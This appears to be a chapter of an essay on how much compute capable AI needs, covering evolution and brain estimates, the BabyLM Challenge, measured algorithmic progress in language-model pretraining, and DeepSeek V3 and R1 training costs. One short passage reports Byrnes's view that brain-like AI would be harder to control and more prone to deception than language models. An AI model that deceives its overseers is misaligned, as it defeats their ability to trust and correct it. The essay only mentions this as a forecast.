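Cotra thinks engineers could do much better than evolution. Population size depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and nothing kept it small to save computation. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because many clever animals die by accident. Her best evidence is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. It took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is less than a second's worth of evolution by her estimate. If engineers searched no more efficiently than evolution, AlphaStar would be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like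 animals. However, her estimate of evolution's computation could be too low, because it counts only computation inside nervous systems, and anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings.

The two sums measure different things. Everything that evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. Most of an adult's knowledge therefore has to come from learning. An engineer who already had the brain's learning algorithm and its head start from evolution might need roughly 10²⁴ FLOP to train one system. An engineer who had neither would first have to search for them, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. AI companies already do this kind of search on a small scale in their experiments.

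### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks people could find the algorithm behind human intelligence without a huge search, and that it would then need hardly any hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and people use it for vision, language, movement and science. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, and they changed little after humans and chimpanzees separated. People with this same brain design later invented computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", that language models lack it, and that developers make up for this with compute and engineering.

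Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could run at human speed on about one gaming graphics chip, and that training it from scratch would need no more hardware than that. He also estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. Chinchilla, from that year, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 6 × 10²⁰, well below even the 10²² at the bottom of the lifetime range. For him to be right, engineers would have to reproduce the brain's learning with much less arithmetic than Carlsmith's method assigns to it. That is possible, because Carlsmith estimated how much would be enough, not the minimum. But Byrnes bases the guess on his own views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay.

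He does point out that different learning algorithms can get different results from the same compute. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, follow different scaling curves, but this doesn't show that a method 1,000 times better exists.

Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though no one has found it, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof may turn out to be short. He also stresses how little anyone knows about the cortex. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. This supports his claim that there is something left to discover, but decades of research and billions of dollars haven't produced it, which is a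 reason to expect the discovery to be difficult.

In the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, one participant argued that a simple core wouldn't necessarily be quick to find. Another cited Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. If so, a rediscovered brain algorithm might save less compute than Byrnes hopes.

The search might also need a lot of compute. Byrnes expects researchers with small, simple models to make the breakthrough, but he also expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes extremely capable. If he is right about that, researchers couldn't easily tell good ideas from bad ones in small experiments, so they might have to test many at a larger scale.

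### Learning from a child's worth of words

Researchers can't test Byrnes's algorithm, but they can test whether current methods learn well from as few words as a child hears. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Even allowing for tokens that are only pieces of words, that is around 100,000 times as much language.

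Since 2023, researchers have tried to close this gap in an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Its two standard tracks limit training data to 100 million and 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The organisers' English text includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and the simplified version of Wikipedia. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a second limit, on the total number of words a model processes in training, counting repeats. In the larger track this is a billion words, or ten passes through the data.

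*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results under the 2026 rules. Its best model learns how to split words into pieces during training, while ordinary models use a fixed list of pieces. The table compares it with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, which trained on the same 100 million words.

| Test | What it measures | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
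| EWoK | Common sense and discourse | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| COMPS | Properties of concepts | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Entity tracking | What is in each box after items move | 20.0% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

Models trained on these small datasets have learned a good deal of grammar but very little about the world. The best entries in the first challenge, in 2023, outperformed leading large language models on some tests of grammar and language understanding, partly because they went through the text many more times than the rules now allow.

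The gap is much wider for general ability. Large language models can do a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered using prompts for some of the tests, but found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to emerge reliably, so they had to train the models further for each of those tasks. They cite earlier work which found that the circuits behind in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a 13-year-old needs to hear to be able to follow new instructions.

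BabyLM roughly matches the number of words a child encounters, but not the amount of computation a child's brain performs. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit FLOP, so entrants can use larger models or do more arithmetic per word. In practice the models are tiny. One 2025 baseline has 120 million parameters and trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by age 13, over 300,000 times as much. People may learn from so few words partly because their brains do so much computation per word.

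If so, the brain would be evidence that compute can replace data, and a weaker argument for low-compute AI. The competition's 2024 results give this some support, because entries that made more passes through the text did better, which is one reason the organisers introduced the limit. However, Charpentier and colleagues found that scores in 2025 were only partly linked to training compute, and the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task.

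Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so comparing them with models trained only on text is unfair to the models. But extra kinds of input haven't helped models much so far. None of the 2024 entries that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 a new track let models learn from a larger model's feedback, but they generally scored lower than models in the 100-million-word text track.

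### Small brains are still hard to read

A system that computes little can also be hard to understand. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. If Cotra's estimate of 10⁴ FLOP per second is right, any modern computer could easily run its nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces.

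Some of the difficulty comes from measurement. Researchers can't record everything that enters and leaves a living neuron, and a map of connections doesn't show how strongly each signal affects the next cell. But better measurements might not be enough. Jonas and Kording tested this in 2017 on a simulated 6502, an early microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The standard methods of neuroscience revealed interesting patterns, but these didn't explain how the chip processes information, which its designers already knew.

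Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AI to be easier to control either. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that researchers who want to replace language models often promote their work as safer, and sometimes as more interpretable. He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and he expects brain-like AI to be more prone to deception than language models.

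## Language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023: where the efficiency gains came from

Nobody has found the algorithm Byrnes hopes for, which would cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 in one step. But developers have found many smaller improvements since 2012, and together these may have saved even more. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The estimate covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later phase that teaches it to follow instructions or to reason. Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that better methods can replace a very large amount of compute.

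Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main improvements on small models to find out which were responsible for the efficiency gains. Together, the improvements gave less than a tenfold gain. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes that save little compute on a small training run and a great deal on a large one. If so, developers can't use most of the gains as a substitute for large-scale compute, because they need that compute to get them.

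### One multiplier for every training run

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, and 231 of them came with enough information to use. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, dropped the floor E because their data couldn't pin it down, and let the value of each parameter and each token grow over time:

L = A/(N·e^(gt))^a + B/(D·e^(ht))^b

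Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data. If g were 0.35, then after two years a model with 1 billion parameters would do as well as one with 2 billion did at the start, because e^0.7 is about 2. Training compute is 6ND, so the two gains multiply. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving at about this rate for nine years gives the figure of 22,000.

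Over the same period, developers increased the physical compute in their training runs about a millionfold, so even on this estimate, compute contributed more than new ideas did. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets.

Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold gain between any two models in their data, and they warned that the estimate is no evidence that very small models could match much larger ones. Its main weakness is that the formula applies the same yearly multiplier to every training run, whatever its size. Newer models were usually also larger, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a new method would have helped as much on a small run. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this link between compute and measured efficiency might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

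### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues defined the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). The gain might be 2 at one value of C and 3 at another.

The function follows from the two methods' scaling laws. Suppose that the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) with the old method and B·K^(−b) with the new one, where K is the new method's compute. The two models perform equally well when

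A·C^(−a) = B·K^(−b)

Solving for K gives

K = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

and dividing C by K gives the gain:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. The constants A and B determine where the two curves cross, and below that point the old method is better.

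The same formula applies to methods that increase the compute needed for training. An interpretable design that needs twice the compute of an ordinary one has a gain of one half. If the two designs have the same exponent, the factor of two holds at any scale. If the interpretable design has a lower exponent, the factor will grow with scale, and a test on small models will understate it.

### Testing improvements one at a time

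Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a very poor loss, equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
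|---|---|
| Rescaling the vectors before each layer's steps instead of after them | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Encoding a token's position by rotating its vector instead of adding a fixed wave pattern | 1.44 |
| A newer function (SwiGLU) in the feed-forward step | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

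These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four improvements at once. If the separately measured gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

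A likely reason is that designers choose components to work together. An old component may do worse in a modern network than it did in its original one, so replacing it with a newer component makes the newer one look more valuable than it was. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate total progress.

Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might reduce it by a factor of 1.6, and better data by a factor of 3. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

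### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer's attention step can look back at each earlier token directly. To test whether this difference matters more at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each design, they tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters, at 11 sizes.

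Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a curve to each model's best results at each level of compute, C. The reducible loss was about 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, 74.9·C^(−0.089) for the Retro Transformer and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for the modern one. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so they treat the efficiency gain between them as roughly constant at all scales. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, which is the earlier threshold of 5.3 minus the floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

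Putting the constants for the LSTM and the modern transformer into the formula for f(C) shows how the gain grows. The published constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to a modern transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 93 |
| 10²² | 340 |

The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the transformer would have been a useful improvement, but at 10²² FLOP it would have made the LSTM obsolete.

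Ho and colleagues had estimated nearly the same gain from the transformer at two compute budgets, 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. But their formula gave transformers and older networks the same exponents and let the transformer lower the reducible loss only by a fixed percentage, so the estimated gain could grow little with compute. Gundlach and colleagues were able to give each design its own exponent because they trained the networks themselves under matched conditions.

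Their comparison may even understate the transformer's advantage. They trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers seem to gain more from long passages than LSTMs do.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other change that depended on scale was in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of that rule, parameters grow in proportion to C^0.73 and tokens to C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, and applying this finding let Chinchilla beat a model four times its size.

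Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to experimenting on small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and starting every model's training with a warm-up period of the same length. The error hardly mattered in small runs. The table compares Kaplan and colleagues' rule with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that developers adopted after Chinchilla. The gain is calculated with a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants.

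| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | 20 tokens per parameter | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 290 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 2.9 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 29 billion parameters, 580 billion tokens | 7.3 |

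At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two rules recommend almost the same model, so the correction would have saved almost no compute. At 10²³ FLOP, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would have built a model over seven times as large as the corrected rule recommends and trained it on about an eighth as much text. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed either rule, so the formula gives only the potential savings from the correction.

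### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues then put the pieces together for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Moving from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352. Rebalancing parameters and data contributes 3.7. Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts, contributes about 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

(The factors are rounded.) Gains multiply, so the natural way to divide up the credit is by logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

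(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.547 + 0.568) / 3.526 = 0.88

So 88% of the progress, measured this way, came from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the total, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many minor innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

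The combined gain from the two changes is more certain than each change's share of it. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, rebalancing would reduce compute by a factor of about 2.4 at this budget instead of 3.7. But the experiments compared LSTMs with transformers whose parameters and data were already well balanced, and Gundlach and colleagues derived the figure for Kaplan's rule from that result. A smaller gain from rebalancing therefore means a larger one from the transformer, and the combined gain hardly changes.

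The size of the gain also depends on which model's budget is held fixed. The 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's budget, and the two factors together mean that an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match it. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the same fitted curves imply that a transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much compute. The second figure is the better guide to how much compute a new idea can save someone trying to match an existing result.

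The measured yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but no new ideas. Their methods would appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because that gap widens with scale, but would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured progress against that baseline would be zero. Part of what Ho and colleagues measured as a steady flow of new ideas may have been one idea, the 2017 transformer, whose advantage grew with compute.

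### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of this account is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure extends the curves to a budget about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent can change the result substantially. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% up or down, while holding the curves to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end is well above the 22,000 they set out to explain. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain throughout, so the 88% figure is more reliable than the 3,360 figure.

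The exponents could also be wrong. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is about half the 0.18 that the corrected Chinchilla constants imply. Another team that used the same tokenizer and similar data found values between 0.092 and 0.106, which suggests that the setup explains much of the difference. The LSTM's exponent is a bigger concern, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might raise it and shrink the gap between the two architectures.

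Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with data either, and that could be a large omission. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, improvements in data quality may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because a cleaner dataset and a method that learns more from each token have the same effect in their formula. Nobody has established whether better data helps small runs as much as large ones.

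### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large training runs but question what this says about the future. They contrast two simple models. Let Q be the quality of the available methods and T the training compute. In the usual model,

capability = Q × T

so doubling Q is always as good as doubling T. In the other, which they offer as an extreme case,

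capability = min(Q, T) × T

where min(Q, T) is the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 10, raising Q from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing until compute increases too. If the second model were accurate, progress would soon stop without more compute, however good the ideas.

They point out that the historical record could have another explanation. AI companies were expanding their budgets quickly throughout the period, so they had a strong incentive to look for methods that worked well at large scale and little use for tricks that helped only small models. If compute had stopped growing, the same researchers might have looked for ways to do more with small runs, as some academic groups already do. On this view, the 88% reflects what people chose to work on and doesn't limit what small-scale methods could achieve.

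One figure from the same paper supports the objection. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. This progress is rapid, but the target is fixed and modest, and programmers have competed to train small models of this kind faster. Cunningham and colleagues credit the fall to better algorithms, but training time also depends on hardware, so algorithms may account for only part of it.

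Other evidence suggests that discoveries are harder to make with little compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and concluded that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that a method with a better exponent may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the old one, so researchers without much compute could discard it. This supports what they say about finding large-scale methods. It doesn't rule out undiscovered methods that work well at small scale, which would at least take little compute to test.

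### Faster estimates and what they mean for a small developer

More recent estimates of yearly progress are mostly higher than Ho and colleagues' threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

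score = k · log(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much the score rises as compute increases, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta used the same recipe at several sizes within each generation. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

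This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the slope, k. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 per year, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Like the older estimate, the estimate assumes that progress is the same at every scale, because there weren't enough data to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 every year from 2023 to 2025. Catch-up progress means reaching a level that earlier models had already reached. The estimate fits a trend line to the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time, whether or not they were the most capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a similar but smaller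 effect, with their estimate rising from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest scores.

The older estimate measures progress in predicting text after pretraining alone, while MIRI's includes post-training, which can improve benchmark scores without much extra training compute. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which raises scores but shifts some of the compute from training to inference. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought its estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks and because test questions leak into training data over time.

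Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can also make the small model look more efficient than it is, because its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

The table shows how long a small developer would have to wait to repeat someone else's result with a budget 1,000 times smaller than the original, assuming that each yearly rate continues and applies at every scale.

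| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until a thousandth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: most capable models | about 6 | 3.9 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: models with the best methods | about 9 | 3.1 |
| MIRI: catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

The fastest rates of efficiency gain can't apply to very small runs for long. At 60 times a year, three years of gains would reduce the compute needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is only four times the compute of the BabyLM baseline, a model that hadn't learned to do new tasks from instructions. Either the rate slows, or it holds only above some minimum budget.

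The table omits Gundlach and colleagues' results because they don't imply a fixed yearly rate for a given target. Along the path of growing budgets, the total gain averages about 2.1 times a year. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only a factor of 20. Hardware efficiency would have improved by a factor of 32 in ten years if it doubled every two. On these figures, that developer would have gained more by waiting for better chips than from all the published improvements in training methods.

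Even if the optimistic estimates are right, efficiency gains don't help a small developer catch up with the largest companies. If a new method cuts everyone's compute needs by a factor of 6, a company with 1,000 times more compute uses it too and keeps its 1,000-fold advantage. The small developer can, however, match last year's results cheaply, partly by using research that others paid for. Figures such as DeepSeek's reported training cost for its V3 model leave out the cost of that research.

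## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a cheaper model trained to write readable reasoning

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that training it had cost $5.6 million. That makes V3 evidence about how much compute a capable model needs. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which is built on the same pretrained model and writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 is evidence about whether a developer can make a capable model's reasoning readable, and what the developer has to give up to do so.

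### How V3 saves compute and money

V3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward step uses all of its parameters on every token. V3 divides most of these steps into many smaller networks, called experts, each with a learned vector. The model compares the token's vector with the experts' vectors, picks the few experts that match best, and adds up their outputs, giving better matches more weight. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token.

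If the model sent most tokens to a few experts, the others would be little used. To prevent this, the training program slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this hurts performance less than the usual remedy, which adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so dividing the network into experts doesn't give its parts stated meanings.

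DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. As a transformer generates text, it stores two vectors for each earlier token in every attention unit: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In each layer, V3 instead stores one much shorter vector per token, from which it reconstructs the keys and values, and a small vector for position. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It would also have helped in training R1, which involved generating millions of long answers.

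The third saving came from using 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training, where developers had normally used 16-bit ones. This speeds up the chips and takes less memory, which lowers the price of each operation but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

### Working out the compute

Only the parameters that a token uses count towards training compute, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

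C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. This ratio probably overstates the compute-equivalent gain, because such a model would likely have been better than V3. Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at only a factor of 2.

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model of March 2023, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly six times V3's. V3 came out 21 months later and was at least as capable, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about three a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the same rate for earlier language models, so on this comparison V3 was efficient but in line with the trend. It still took about ten times as much compute as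 GPT-3.

The table gives DeepSeek's published costs, which assume that renting an H800, the Nvidia chip it used, costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1: everything after V3's pretraining | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

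The pretraining figure is believable. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, well within what an H800 can do.

But the total covers only one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total doesn't cover salaries either. The post-training figure is also misleading on its own, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and 5,000 chip-hours could hardly have been enough to train that model too. R1's $294,000 leaves out the cost of the pretrained model it started from and of preparatory experiments on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

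V3 may also have benefited from compute that other companies paid for. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the reasoning model, acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it collected these pages by ordinary web crawling and didn't deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on a large model

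DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The program rewarded a correct final answer, which it could check against a known solution or by running code, and it also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers. It then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

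advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question.

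R1-Zero had no examples of human reasoning to copy in this phase. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

When DeepSeek first tried the same method on small models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion, neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Size wasn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally tuned version. A model probably has to be able to solve some problems before this kind of training can help it.

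### Distillation compared with direct training

DeepSeek then tried distillation. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated during R1's development, and trained smaller models to predict them token by token, with no reinforcement learning. It also ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to see whether a smaller model could reach the same level without training on these examples.

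| Test | Direct reinforcement learning, 32B | Distilled from R1, 32B | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model scored higher than the directly trained one on every test, and by more than 25 points on AIME. Its extra training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, less than a thousandth of the compute for V3's pretraining. The training examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and the model went through them two or three times. The direct run took over 10,000 steps with 512 sampled answers in each, so that model wrote more than 5 million answers during training.

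Both models had the same architecture and the same starting parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter network was capable of the better reasoning, but its own trial and error hadn't found it. A much larger model had found it, and the small one could then learn it by copying the larger model's results. In this sense, the small model's capability still depended on large-scale compute. The compute used to train the small model doesn't include what was used to train the larger one, although one large model can teach any number of small ones.

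This is one comparison with one recipe, and a better form of reinforcement learning might narrow the gap. DeepSeek nonetheless concludes that small models that rely on reinforcement learning need enormous compute and may still not match distilled ones. It adds that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. None of its distilled models matched R1 on the four tests in the table.

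The student model also took a lot of compute to train before distillation, though the distilled model takes little to run. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 series on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3 used.

Some abilities also transfer better than others. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored lower than GPT-4o on the science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and on programming (16.9% against 32.9%). A very small network seems able to hold methods for working through a mathematics problem but not broad knowledge.

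### The 2026 models and the lag behind closed ones

DeepSeek's later models show a similar split between reasoning and knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. At its highest reasoning setting, Flash beat the previous best open model on code and mathematics. It scored far below Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek expected because models with more parameters retain more knowledge from pretraining.

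A newer version of the small model has since closed much of that gap. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's and has comparable knowledge, while using far fewer parameters per token and much less attention memory. DeepSeek ran these evaluations itself. It also trained the new model on more diverse data, so the gain doesn't come from architecture alone. Fewer active parameters don't guarantee less training compute either, because in the formula C = 6ND, compute (C) stays the same if the number of active parameters (N) halves and the number of training tokens (D) doubles.

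DeepSeek's models are open, meaning anyone can download their parameters, whereas the leading American companies keep most of theirs closed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In late 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have shrunk fourfold. Both estimates also compare only released models, and companies may have better ones they haven't released.

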